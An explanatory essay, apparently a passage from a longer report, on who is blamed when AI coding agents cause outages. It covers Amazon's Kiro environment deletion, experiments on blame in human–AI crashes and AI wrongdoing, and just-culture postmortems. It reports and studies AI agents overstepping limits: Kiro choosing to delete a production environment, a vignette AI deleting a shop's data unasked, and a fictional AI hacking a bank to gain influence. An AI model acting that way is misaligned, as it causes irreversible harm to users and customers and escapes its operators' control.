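Amazon has a strong argument that the same thing could have happened "with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". A script with that role could have deleted the environment, as could an engineer who typed the wrong command. A narrower role would have protected the environment whatever Kiro tried to do. Fixing the permissions therefore protects against mistakes by engineers, scripts and future agents, while retraining one agent protects against only some of them. PocketOS's founder drew a similar lesson from his own outage.

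Amazon also told CRN that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless users configure it differently (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). Amazon's remedy fits its diagnosis of a misconfigured role, since it introduced mandatory peer review for production access in general, not just for AI. The admission is somewhat more credible because it is awkward for a company that sells access controls to its cloud customers.

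Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, reaches a similar view from outside the company. Orosz writes that if an engineer deletes two lines of code and the server crashes, the engineer is at fault, not the text editor. By the same reasoning, an engineer who gives an agent no guardrails is responsible for what it does.

But Kiro, unlike a text editor, chose what to do. The role made the deletion possible, and it happened because Kiro chose that action, so both are but-for causes. Amazon's argument shows that a person could have deleted the environment, but not how likely a person would have been to do so.

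To take invented numbers, suppose a company's engineers carry out 10,000 repairs a year using a role that gives them more permissions than they need. If a person wrongly deletes a production environment in one repair out of 100,000, the company can expect one such outage every ten years. If an agent does so in one repair out of 1,000, the company can expect ten a year. The role is equally misconfigured in both cases, but with the agent, a weakness the company might never have noticed becomes urgent. A company that gives an agent its engineers' permissions is relying on the agent's judgement being about as good as theirs.

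Nobody has published real figures of this kind for Kiro. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* quotes Brent Ellis, an analyst at the research company Forrester, who expects more such incidents. He says human operators understand the overall environment and what they shouldn't do, whereas an AI will use whatever it can access to reach its goal. That is plausible, but it is one analyst's opinion. Deleting an environment and rebuilding it from saved settings is a normal repair in a test system, and tired engineers have done it in the wrong place. The information Kiro had in December isn't public, so it's hard to say how strange its choice was.

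### Who was the "user"?

Amazon's own account leaves open the possibility that the engineer running Kiro didn't make the mistake, although "user error" sounds as if they did. Amazon said the staff member had "broader permissions than expected", which suggests that the extent of the access surprised somebody. Engineers at large companies often don't set their own permissions. If another team created the role, the engineer may have made no mistake with it. Amazon hasn't said who configured the role.

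Amazon hasn't said whether Kiro asked for authorisation before acting. The engineer may have approved the deletion or turned the prompts off earlier, or someone else may have set Kiro up to run without them. According to Gizmodo, Kiro's changes normally need two people's approval, but in this case Amazon's systems treated the agent as an extension of its operator and gave it the same permissions. Letting an agent inherit all of its operator's permissions is a design decision, and engineers on an ordinary team probably had little say in it.

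Management had also been pushing staff to use Kiro. Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely. Gizmodo adds that the company steered employees towards Kiro over rival products that many of them preferred. Amazon made peer review mandatory only after the outage. Even Orosz, who holds the engineer responsible, concedes that agents can fail in ways developers don't expect until they have experienced it, and that incentives to use AI for as much work as possible lead to overuse. None of this proves that the target influenced the engineer in December, but it does mean that the people who decided how widely Kiro would be used, and with how little review, had a part in the outage that the phrase "user error" leaves out.

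In the PocketOS case, four companies had reasons to contradict one another, and readers learned a good deal from the argument. In its own case, Amazon filled three of the four roles. It sells Kiro by subscription, so it had a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that cleared the agent, and no separate company had both the records and the motive to object. The only insiders who contradicted Amazon were anonymous employees. Whether the engineer or the agent made the error matters a great deal to the engineer but hardly matters to customers, since Amazon is responsible for both.

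Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, a commentary on the dispute, accuses Amazon of choosing to "torch its own engineers' reputations" to avoid admitting that its AI tool might have played a role. That goes somewhat further than the evidence, since Amazon named nobody and the coverage mentions no disciplinary action. But Amazon called the outage "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". This is very close to the pattern Elish describes, in which the technology is presented as faultless and a human as the faulty part.

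### The March 2026 memo

Three weeks later, the same argument arose over Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reports that the site had four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour one in which shoppers couldn't check out or see product prices. Amazon devoted its regular retail technology meeting on 10 March to the problem. The briefing note for the meeting, which Orosz quotes from the Financial Times, described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected many systems, and mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes". The contributing factors it listed included new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established".

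Somebody removed the reference to AI before the meeting, according to a CNBC report that Tech Brew cites. Amazon then said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that the cause of that incident was "unrelated to AI". It said an engineering team had made a user error, which Amazon's systems had allowed to have a broader impact than it should have. But Fortune reports that Amazon attributed the incident to an engineer following inaccurate advice from an AI agent, which makes "unrelated" hard to accept.

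The deletion may have been an innocent correction, since the note was wrong to blame AI for a trend if AI was involved in only one incident. But the line about missing safeguards was the part of the note that extended responsibility to managers, because establishing safeguards for a new tool is their job. Without that line, readers would look for the cause in individual changes and the engineers who made them. Amazon's public statement was fairer in this respect than its February one, because it at least faulted the company's systems for letting the error spread.

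The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior colleague to sign off AI-assisted changes, which Amazon disputed. Such review can catch mistakes, but it also creates another person to blame. A senior engineer who has to approve dozens of machine-written changes a day, with little time for each, is in a position rather like Vasquez's, and their signature will make them easy to identify after an outage.

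### When does the nearest person deserve the blame?

Careless operators can abuse Elish's idea, because almost any operator can point to a badly designed system. An engineer who reads "this will permanently delete the production database", knows what it means and clicks "approve" to get home earlier deserves serious criticism, however poor the company's backups are. Vasquez also deserved some criticism, because she knew the rule about phones and had time to act.

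Blame also isn't a fixed quantity. Her fault didn't make Uber's decision to remove the second employee any more reasonable. An operator can therefore deserve blame and still be a moral crumple zone, if the operator's blame takes the place of everybody else's. Four questions help to separate deserved blame from blame that the operator absorbs for others:

| Question | Safety driver in Tempe | Engineer in the Kiro outage |
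| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the person have the time, information and authority to prevent the harm? | Yes; the NTSB estimated two to four seconds for an attentive driver | Unclear; Amazon hasn't said whether Kiro asked for approval |
| Did the person know of the danger or break a known rule? | Yes; Uber banned phone use while driving | Unclear; the permissions were "broader than expected", perhaps to the engineer as well |
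| Would a careful colleague in the same job probably have done the same? | Probably not for the streaming; lapses of attention are common in such work | Possibly; the reports suggest that others had also let AI tools work unattended |
| Did people with more control answer for their part? | Partly; Uber settled with the family and changed its practices but faced no charges | Partly; Amazon added safeguards but put the outage down to "user error" |

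For Tempe, the answers support both some blame for Vasquez and the complaint that the criminal case stopped with her. For Kiro, most of the answers are in Amazon's records: the log of what the agent proposed and who approved it, the history of the role, and the review rules that applied to the team. If the log shows that the engineer approved a deletion clearly marked as affecting production, "user error" fairly describes much of what happened. If another team had set the role too broadly and Kiro was running unattended in the way managers had encouraged, the engineer did little more than start the tool.

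## Whom do people blame in experiments?

Elish drew the idea of the moral crumple zone from a few famous accidents. Psychologists have since run experiments with invented ones. In a typical experiment, participants read a short story, called a vignette, about an accident and rate how much each party is to blame. The researchers change a detail between versions and compare the ratings. Participants don't always blame the nearest human. Their ratings depend a lot on whether that person also made a mistake and on who chose the harmful action.

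### Crashes with one driver and with two

The best-known experiments are about self-driving cars. Awad and Levine (2020) described crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a person and a machine killed a pedestrian. One was driving, and the other was on standby and could override. In one version, the driver was steering safely and the standby swerved into the pedestrian. In the other, the driver was heading for the pedestrian and the standby did nothing, so both had made a mistake.

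When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, participants put most of the blame on the one that made it. When both did, they blamed the machine less than the human. An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), gives the averages for the first study, in which 786 Americans rated the drivers from 0 to 100. These averages combine ratings of blame and causal responsibility.

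| Both made a mistake | Rating of the driver | Rating of the standby |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human driving, machine on standby | 78 | 53 |
| Machine driving, human on standby | 57 | 73 |
| Two humans | 74 | 74 |
| Two machines | 68 | 69 |

People blamed the machine 11 to 15 points less when it shared the car with a human. But they blamed the human about as much as in the car with two humans, so the blame taken off the machine disappeared rather than shifting to the human. This differs somewhat from a crumple zone, where the human takes the blame, although the manufacturer benefits either way.

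The gap also varied a lot. In the published paper, it was about 17 points in the first two studies and less than 3 in the fifth and largest, which had 2,000 participants.

In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) seem to have found the opposite, since their participants blamed machines more than humans for the same mistakes. The difference lies in the design of their two studies, which had 198 and 317 participants. Every crash involved a single driver, with nobody on standby who could have corrected the error, and each participant read only about human drivers or only about machines. Those who read about machines also expected more mistakes, so a belief that machines drive better doesn't explain the harsher blame. The researchers suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard, but they had no data to test this.

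Both results can be true, because people may judge a machine harshly when it acts alone but less harshly when a person should have caught its mistake. An engineer who approves each of a coding agent's commands is much like the human on standby. An agent that runs unattended overnight is closer to the machine acting alone, although a person still started it.

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) came closest to testing Elish's idea directly. Its 250 participants read about a car that had driven itself for a long time, met a situation it couldn't handle and demanded that the driver take over at once. The driver didn't, and the car crashed. The driver had been paying full attention in one version, and looking for a podcast, reading the news or daydreaming in the others.

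Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but they didn't blame the driver any less. In the study's statistical model, blame for the car and its manufacturer was more than 50 points lower than blame for the driver on a 100-point scale. Distraction added only about 10 points to the driver's rating, so even an attentive driver was blamed far more than the manufacturer. Drivers whose minds had wandered got about as much blame as drivers who had chosen to do something else. If people judge engineers the same way, an engineer whose attention lapsed at the three-hundredth approval prompt would get little sympathy.

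The stories described the driver's behaviour in detail but not what the manufacturer knew or could have designed differently. Participants who mentioned the manufacturer's shortcomings in their written comments tended to blame the driver less. Telling readers about the company's failings might therefore reduce how much they blame the driver, and a later experiment tested this.

### Who chose the harmful action?

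Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five studies with British and American participants. All of them used versions of one story, in which an AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank after a conversation with a user named Henry Brown. In the second study, about 160 people each read one of three versions:

- Brown tells the AI to make money quickly by breaking into accounts at the bank.
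- Brown asks the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack the bank.
- Brown only mentions that he needs funds for a political campaign. The AI concludes that money would increase its own influence, and hacks the bank.

A fourth study added the AI's developer to the first two versions. In the version where Brown ordered the hacking, the developer had learned in testing that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the AI chose the hacking, the developer had failed to run adequate security tests. The table shows the average blame for each party on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants rated each party separately, so the figures don't have to add up to 100.

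| Version | User | AI | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User orders the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 | Not in the story |
| User sets the goal, AI chooses to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 | Not in the story |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 | Not in the story |
| User orders the hacking, developer ignored test results | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| User sets the goal, AI chooses to hack, developer skipped tests | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

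Participants mostly blamed whoever had chosen the hacking. Blame barely changed when the AI also chose its own goal. These results go against the crumple-zone idea, at least when the facts are clear. The PocketOS outage resembles the second version, in which participants blamed the AI considerably more than the human.

Participants also disagreed widely. In the second version, their blame ratings for the user, Brown, averaged 49.7 with a standard deviation of 31 points, so some must have thought he had done little wrong while others blamed him heavily.

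In their third study, Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that the AI told Brown to make money quickly and Brown decided to hack the bank. Brown got 93.9 points of blame for that decision, whereas the AI had received 73.7 for the same one. The AI also got less blame for giving the vague instruction, at 25.9 points against Brown's 49.7. Participants therefore blamed the AI less than the human in each role, but when the AI had chosen the crime, they still blamed it more than the human who gave the instruction.

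Adding a negligent developer to the second version lowered blame for the user, Brown, by 13 points. The AI's blame fell by about 5 points, which could easily be due to chance. Brown's drop is striking because this version also gave participants a new reason to criticise him. He had gone grocery shopping while the AI worked, and the developer said it expected users to supervise continuously. The statistical evidence is fairly weak, since a 13-point drop would turn up by chance about 4% of the time if the developer made no difference, and the two versions came from separate studies. When Brown had ordered the hacking himself, mentioning the developer did not reduce his blame.

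The fifth study split the AI into a language model, which planned the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carried them out. When the AI had chosen to hack, participants rated the tool as more of a cause than the model (78.4 vs. 68.7) and blamed it more (79.3 vs. 69.9). When Brown had ordered the hacking, they rated the two similarly.

This result suggests that people blame the part that touches the damaged system, but it might worry tool vendors more than it should. The story said that the tool "autonomously" retrieved credentials and made the transfers, which made the tool sound like a decision-maker. The scaffolding around a real coding agent mostly runs the commands that the model writes, so an engineer who knew this might well blame the model more.

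Carro and Lagnado told participants exactly who had decided what, which is often unknown after a real accident. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with about 1,800 participants in total, in which a two-member team at a bank mishandled loan applications, for instance by discriminating against some applicants. The story deliberately didn't show which member had caused the error. Participants held the human member 7 to 14 points more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was a second human.

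They did so even when they had to imagine being that team member. In one comparison, participants gave themselves 55.6 points alongside an AI and 45.3 alongside a human. The researchers think people consider an AI less free to act and so assume the human was in charge. They hadn't registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes the results somewhat less secure, but the effect appeared in all four studies. Operators therefore have a strong reason to want complete logs of what an agent did, because the human will probably get more of the blame if nobody can tell who made a mistake.

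### The shop owner's lost data

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) is the closest experiment to a coding-agent outage. In it, 199 Americans acted as jurors in lawsuits over harm involving AI. There were four invented cases, one of which concerned deleted data. Each participant judged two, which produced 398 sets of answers.

The owner of an online electronics shop suggests that he and his neighbour, who runs a restaurant, share a server to save money. The shop owner manages the server but doesn't label whose files are whose, and he ignores two emails from the hosting company recommending its free backups. Later the restaurant owner gives the server's password to an AI system, asks it to fix his slow website and doesn't mention the shop's data. The AI finds the disk full. Since complaints about food deliveries must be resolved within two days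 of delivery, it assumes that order data older than a week is useless, and deletes it without asking. Most of that data belongs to the shop, which loses $100,000. The shop owner sues the restaurant owner and the company behind the AI.

Nguyen and colleagues call that company the "deployer", which is misleading here because the company built the AI and offered it to the public, so it is both model developer and tool vendor. The restaurant owner, whom they call the "user", is much closer to a deploying firm and its operator. The shop owner ran the server and skipped the backups, so he isn't an innocent downstream customer like the car-rental businesses that relied on PocketOS. The hosting company isn't a party to the case.

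Before the first case, participants learned three tests for "legally relevant fault". The party must have acted without reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and that kind of harm must have been foreseeable. The experiment then had three phases:

1. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI company and the AI itself.
2. The researchers explained that an AI isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and participants divided the 100% again among the other three.
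3. Participants learned how a court would turn their percentages into money, and divided the fault a third time with a calculator showing the amounts.

In the first phase, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one of their two cases. They did so more often when the AI had clearly contributed to the harm. In the data-loss case, 37.1% of answers assigned it some fault, compared with 9.5% in a diet-plan case where the AI had given a proper warning.

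Participants who blamed the AI disagreed about the company's role. In the data-loss case, one juror gave the AI 65% of the fault and the company none, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35% but thought it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it. Participants who thought of AI as humanlike, crediting the systems they used every day with self-control or feelings, were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the story.

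When the AI was removed from the list, participants gave the shop owner an average of 41.2% of the fault in the data-loss case and divided the rest between the restaurant owner and the AI company. The researchers had designed the story to suggest 50% for the shop owner and 25% for each of the others, so participants blamed him somewhat less than expected.

The design relied on the path model of blame, which the psychologist Bertram Malle and two colleagues proposed in 2014. In this model, people assigning blame ask whether a party helped cause the harm and, if so, whether it did so intentionally. If it didn't, they ask whether it had an obligation to prevent the harm and whether it could have. Someone who caused harm intentionally deserves the most blame, followed by someone who caused it unintentionally but had both the obligation and the ability to prevent it, then someone who had only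 one of the two, and then someone who had neither.

In the data-loss case, the shop owner had promised to look after the server and could have backed it up. The restaurant owner could have mentioned the shop's data but had no duty to manage the server. The AI company could easily have made its product require confirmation before deleting files. According to the researchers' answer key, the company had no obligation to check who owned the data.

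That last answer is debatable, since a company could have a duty to make its product ask before deleting anything, whoever owns the files. But participants had to match most of the answer key to pass an attention check, which may have made them more likely to blame the shop owner and less likely to blame the company.

The model predicted the order of blame well, so it can help to decide which party deserves more. When it ranked one party above another, participants gave the higher-ranked party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against about 58% if the shares had been assigned at random. It was much worse at predicting amounts, so it can't be used to decide how much more one party deserves than another. Parties with identical answers to the model's questions received shares within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time, against 27% at random.

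In the third phase, some legal rules had a threshold, such as a share of fault at which the victim loses all compensation. Few participants adjusted their findings to cross one. Only 10 of 258 sets of answers crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that had learned rules without thresholds. One participant reduced the shop owner's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save his compensation, and gave the same reasons as before.

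### Where did the AI's share of the fault go?

When participants could no longer blame the AI, they had to assign its share of the blame to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when blame moves from the AI to the victim or the user instead of to the company behind the AI. They measure it in two ways.

The absolute measure assumes that the company should take over the AI's whole share of the blame, much as an employer answers for an employee, and counts any of that share that goes elsewhere as leakage. The proportional measure is stricter. It assumes only that the shares of the company, the user and the victim stay in the same proportions as before, so if the AI had a share of *a* per cent, each of the other shares is multiplied by 100 / (100 − *a*). Leakage is whatever the user and the victim receive beyond that.

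One participant's answers about a leaked novel show the difference. An author emailed the unpublished novel to a friend, an editor, who uploaded it to an AI system without asking. The company trained the AI on the upload, strangers got the AI to reproduce long excerpts, and the author lost a book deal. The participant first gave the AI 15% of the fault, so the factor is 100 / 85, or about 1.18.

| | Author (victim) | Editor (user) | AI company | AI |
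| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First answer | 10% | 35% | 40% | 15% |
| If the company took the AI's whole share | 10% | 35% | 55% | – |
| If all shares grew in proportion | 11.8% | 41.2% | 47.1% | – |
| Second answer | 25% | 45% | 30% | – |

By the absolute measure, 15 points leaked to the author and 10 to the editor, 25 in total. That is more than the AI's original share, because removing the AI from the list also led the participant to blame the company less, cutting its share from 40% to 30%. By the proportional measure, about 13 points leaked to the author and 4 to the editor, 17 in total.

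A second participant began with the same four numbers and ended with 12% for the author, 41% for the editor and 47% for the company. Eight points leaked by the absolute measure but none by the proportional measure, because this participant had raised all three shares by the same proportion.

Ninety-seven sets of answers gave the AI some fault. By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of them (73%). It went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, which can't be applied to the two sets that gave the AI all the fault, blame leaked in 26 of 95 (27%).

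The 73% figure depends on a contested view of what the company owes. Scaling the remaining shares up evenly seems natural when one name disappears from a list, but anyone who did so would usually count as leaking blame. The 27% figure is better evidence that people shift blame towards the humans nearby, but it isn't a net figure, because other participants gave the company more than its proportional share. One of them began with the same numbers as the participant in the table and gave all 15 points to the company.

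The experiment also had no group that answered twice with the AI still on the list, so some participants may have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the AI. They could see their earlier answers, so they hadn't forgotten them. The safest reading is that a sizeable minority shifts blame from an AI to the user or the victim. This can cost a shop owner money if their compensation shrinks with each point of fault assigned to them.

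### Do operators blame themselves?

Most of these experiments measure how outsiders judge an accident. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) instead gave 274 people the role of drone operator. They watched videos from a simulated delivery drone in ten critical situations, such as bad weather. The screen then showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one. For some participants, an AI system greyed out unsafe actions, leaving four, two or only one. They could also reject all the available actions. In the last round, every option led to a crash, and afterwards participants rated how responsible they felt.

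Participants with only one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who felt about equally responsible. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash, but they didn't rate the AI's developer as more responsible. The paper's abstract says that ratings of the AI itself didn't change, but the results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one option and six.

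An approval prompt in a coding tool resembles the single-option screen. The engineer can accept the agent's command or refuse it, and refusing leaves the original problem unsolved. In the drone experiment, participants refused every option in fewer than 2% of decisions. Engineers who mostly click "approve" may therefore come to feel that the commands aren't really theirs.

Outsiders may not share that feeling. In the study by Beckers and colleagues, participants who knew that a driver had little chance of preventing a crash still put most of the blame on the driver. After an outage, an engineer could feel like a bystander while everyone else sees them as the person who approved the deletion. Approval prompts that offer a real alternative, such as moving the files to a recoverable folder, might narrow the gap between these views, but nobody seems to have tested that with coding agents.

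In both the drone experiment and the one by Nyilasy and colleagues, people seem to have felt responsible to the extent that they saw themselves as having a choice. This may explain why the drone result seems to conflict with that of Nyilasy and colleagues, whose participants took more responsibility when they worked with an AI. Those participants imagined being bank employees who were free to act, while some drone operators had only one option.

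### When does the human become a crumple zone?

The experiments support Elish's idea best when a person was supposed to supervise the machine and failed to, or when nobody knows which of them made the mistake. They count against it when the story makes clear that the AI chose the harmful action, and more strongly when it also describes a company's negligence. A real outage can fit both descriptions, as when an agent chooses to delete a database while an engineer is supposed to be watching it.

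In that situation, blame depends a lot on who tells the story. The Financial Times's account of the Kiro outage said that the AI chose the deletion, as in the version of the bank story in which participants mostly blamed the AI. Amazon's reply described only a human mistake. If people respond to news as they do to vignettes, the two accounts would lead them to blame different parties for the same outage. A company that controls the records can therefore influence whom people blame without saying anything false. This is an inference, because none of these experiments used competing reports of a real outage.

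To demonstrate a crumple zone, an experiment also has to show that people blame the operator more than the operator's control over the events justifies. Of these experiments, only the one by Beckers and colleagues compared outsiders' blame with those outsiders' estimate of what the person could have done. The 78 points that participants gave a human driver in the shared car may have been fair, because that driver was steering towards a pedestrian.

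Short fictional cases have other weaknesses as evidence about outages. The participants have nothing at stake, whereas a manager who must explain an outage to customers may need somebody to blame. Participants also accept the facts as given, but the parties to a real outage often dispute them. The mock jurors worked without lawyers, expert witnesses or other jurors to argue with. They all had at least a bachelor's degree, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey didn't finish it.

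Most of the stories also involve a death, a crime or discrimination, and people may think differently about a deleted database. The first studies of shared driving date from 2017, when few participants could have used an AI system that acted for them. None of the experiments includes a company in Railway's position, which hosts the data, accepts the agent's request and deletes the backups too, so it is still unknown whether people would blame the infrastructure provider or overlook it because its servers carried out the request.

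## How would a just-culture investigation handle an outage caused by an agent?

Participants in those experiments were given all the facts, but after a real outage an investigator has to collect them, and often the only people who know them are afraid of being blamed. Under an approach called just culture, an organisation promises not to punish honest mistakes, so that people will describe them, but still holds people to account for reckless or deliberate wrongdoing. The idea developed mainly in aviation and medicine, and software companies have their own version, the blameless postmortem.

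### Where does just culture draw the line?

The European Union has written just culture into law. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which covers safety reports in civil aviation, describes a culture that doesn't punish "front-line operators or other persons" for decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but doesn't tolerate "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts". Because the standard depends on the person's experience and training, a mistake that is forgivable in an engineer's first week with a coding agent may be less forgivable after a year.

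The psychologist James Reason, in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), turned the line into a series of questions about the person whose action led to the accident:

1. Did the person intend both the action and the harm? If so, it was sabotage.
2. Had the person taken alcohol or drugs without a medical reason?
3. Did the person knowingly break a safety rule? If so, was the rule available, clear and workable?
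4. Would a colleague with similar training have done the same in the same circumstances? This is the substitution test, which Reason credited to Neil Johnston.
5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts?

Someone who knowingly broke a rule isn't automatically culpable under this scheme. If a firm tells its engineers to read every command an agent runs, and the agent runs 400 an hour, the rule is unworkable and most of the fault lies with whoever wrote it.

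David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, sorted conduct into three kinds, each with its own response. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Kind of conduct | Meaning | Response | Example with a coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human error | A slip that the person didn't intend | Console the person and fix the system | Pasting in the production address instead of the test one |
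| At-risk behaviour | Skipping a safeguard because the risk seems small or everyone does it | Coach the person and remove the incentive | Turning off approval prompts because nothing has ever gone wrong |
| Recklessness | Consciously ignoring a serious and unjustifiable risk | Discipline | Leaving an agent alone with a token that the engineer knows can delete production data |

The response doesn't depend on the damage, so an engineer who turns off the prompts should get the same coaching whether the agent deletes nothing or takes the service down for a day.

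People find these categories hard to apply. In *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture* (Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues, 2026), 449 health workers, managers and public representatives in Spain watched short films of unsafe care and sorted the behaviour into three kinds much like Marx's. Their answers matched the researchers' classification 48.4% of the time overall and 67.4% of the time for recklessness, compared with about 33% expected from guessing. The researchers' classification was only a consensus within their team, so participants who disagreed with it weren't necessarily wrong. Still, the low agreement suggests that an engineer's treatment could depend a good deal on who sat on the panel, especially for conduct in the middle category, which will often include leaving an agent unattended.

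Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, objects to sorting people in this way at all. *Restorative Just Culture* calls such schemes retributive because they typically end in warnings and suspensions. In his restorative approach, Dekker asks who was hurt, what they need and who is obliged to meet that need. These questions bring in people an ordinary investigation leaves out. *Humanizing harm*, which is about healthcare, argues that everyone affected should take part because they are best placed to explore what happened. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, the car-rental businesses could have explained what two days without bookings had cost them and what would put it right.

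### How did software companies adopt it?

John Allspaw brought these ideas to a wide software audience in 2012 with an essay about Etsy, the online marketplace where he worked. He reposted it on his blog, Kitchen Soap, as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. In a blameless postmortem, engineers describe in detail what they did and when, what they saw, and what they had assumed, without fear of punishment. Allspaw argues that punishing an engineer teaches the others to keep quiet. Managers then know less about how people actually do the work, weaknesses stay hidden, and the next failure becomes more likely.

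Allspaw distinguishes two kinds of account of an incident. A "first story" treats human error as the cause and says what the person should have done. A "second story" treats the error as the effect of weaknesses deeper in the organisation, and tries to explain why the action made sense at the time. On whether this approach excuses engineers, Allspaw answers "No", and then "Well, maybe." They escape punishment but are expected to explain the error and help prevent the next one.

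Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes a more formal routine. Teams decide in advance which events require a postmortem, such as any loss of data or downtime beyond a set limit. Senior engineers review the draft, and the company shares the result widely. The writer has to assume that everyone involved meant well and "did the right thing with the information they had". Just-culture investigators don't go that far, because they check whether anyone was reckless. A Google-style postmortem can't clear anyone of recklessness, because its writer never checks for it.

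Google describes an engineer whose release took down a critical service for four minutes. He told the story at a company meeting, where thousands of colleagues applauded him, and he received two small bonuses. But he had tested the release thoroughly and reversed it at once, so he was easy to forgive. An engineer who left an agent running overnight without prompts would be a better test of the culture.

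Amazon says it has used its internal review process, Correction of Error, for more than two decades and applies it whether or not an incident affected customers. It praised this process in the same statement in which it attributed the Kiro outage to "user error", a first story in Allspaw's sense. The internal review may contain a much better second story, but outsiders can't read it.

### Does less punishment lead to more reports?

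All of these practices assume that fear keeps people quiet. The best-known evidence comes from a study that seemed to go wrong. Amy Edmondson, a researcher at Harvard, expected well-led hospital units to have fewer drug errors. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper, investigators tracked errors for six months in eight units at two hospitals, and 159 staff members rated their units in a survey. The investigators found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient-days. The rates were higher in units whose staff thought better of their nurse manager's coaching, with a rank correlation of 0.74. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.)

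Edmondson concluded that the well-led units were probably more willing to report errors, and did not necessarily make more of them. Her reading is supported by the correlation with coaching, which was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports but 0.31 for errors that also turned up in patients' charts. A second researcher, who hadn't seen the error rates, ranked the units by openness and got nearly the same order. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) quotes a nurse from one of the punitive units, who was "made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad".

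Eight units is a tiny sample, though. The survey question closest to punishment, about whether the unit held mistakes against people, also had a weaker correlation with detected errors (0.44), which could easily be due to chance.

Denmark's changes to its reporting laws come closer to an experiment. In 1997 a freedom-of-information law forced the aviation authority to reveal the contents of safety reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007). In 2001 parliament made reporting compulsory, banned the authorities from disclosing the reports, and barred prosecutions based on a person's own report. Over the next two years, reports of flight-safety problems rose by more than 75%, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (Denmark, 2003).

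That rise is less impressive than it sounds. Parliament changed three things at once, and one of the changes made reporting mandatory. Also, if reports had stayed at half their 1996 level until 2001, a 75% rise would have brought them back to only about 88% of that level. The earlier fall is better evidence because the main change in 1997 was to who could read the reports. It shows that people feared exposure, which can bring embarrassment as well as punishment.

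Christensen also describes how the authority learned from the reports that private aircraft were straying onto runways, and ran a safety campaign in response. Reported cases fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006. The total for all kinds of report averaged about 3,700 a year, so pilots hadn't simply stopped reporting. Still, this is one success story, chosen by an official of the authority that ran the system.

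In the United States, pilots and others can send confidential reports to NASA. NASA (2021) explains that the aviation regulator may not use these reports to penalise anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes. According to NASA's *CALLBACK*, more than 10,000 reports arrive each month. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a pilots' association's guidance, says that pilots often file a report to qualify for a waiver of penalties. Immunity seems to attract reports, but some are filed for protection, and those may not be very candid.

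The European figures are harder to interpret. The number of reports filed each year rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019, more than the growth in air traffic would explain, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021). But the regulation also standardised what people had to report, and the Commission couldn't establish whether organisations were following their own just-culture rules.

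*From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (Dekker and Laursen, 2007) follows an organisation of 1,400 people for two years as it replaced a punitive reporting system with a confidential one. Under the old system, staff had confessed to their managers quite readily, because a quick confession satisfied the manager, ended the questions and could keep the matter from the regulator. One employee admitted, "I didn't tell the truth about what took place," and said the manager had encouraged this.

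Under the new system, colleagues who knew the job did the interviews, and the reports became more numerous and more detailed. Staff said this was mainly because they felt they could make a difference, rather than because punishment had been removed. The finding is tentative because it comes from the researchers' interviews in a single organisation, and they had worked closely with its safety staff. If it is right, a company that stops punishing people but never acts on what they say won't learn much.

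Recent research hasn't settled the matter. Mersey Care, an English health trust, had fewer suspensions and more reports of adverse events after it adopted a restorative approach, according to *The last resort*, but this evidence again comes from one organisation. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 quantitative studies of what happens to health workers after an incident. Forty of them measured distress or recovery, and none followed staff over time to see whether they reported more incidents.

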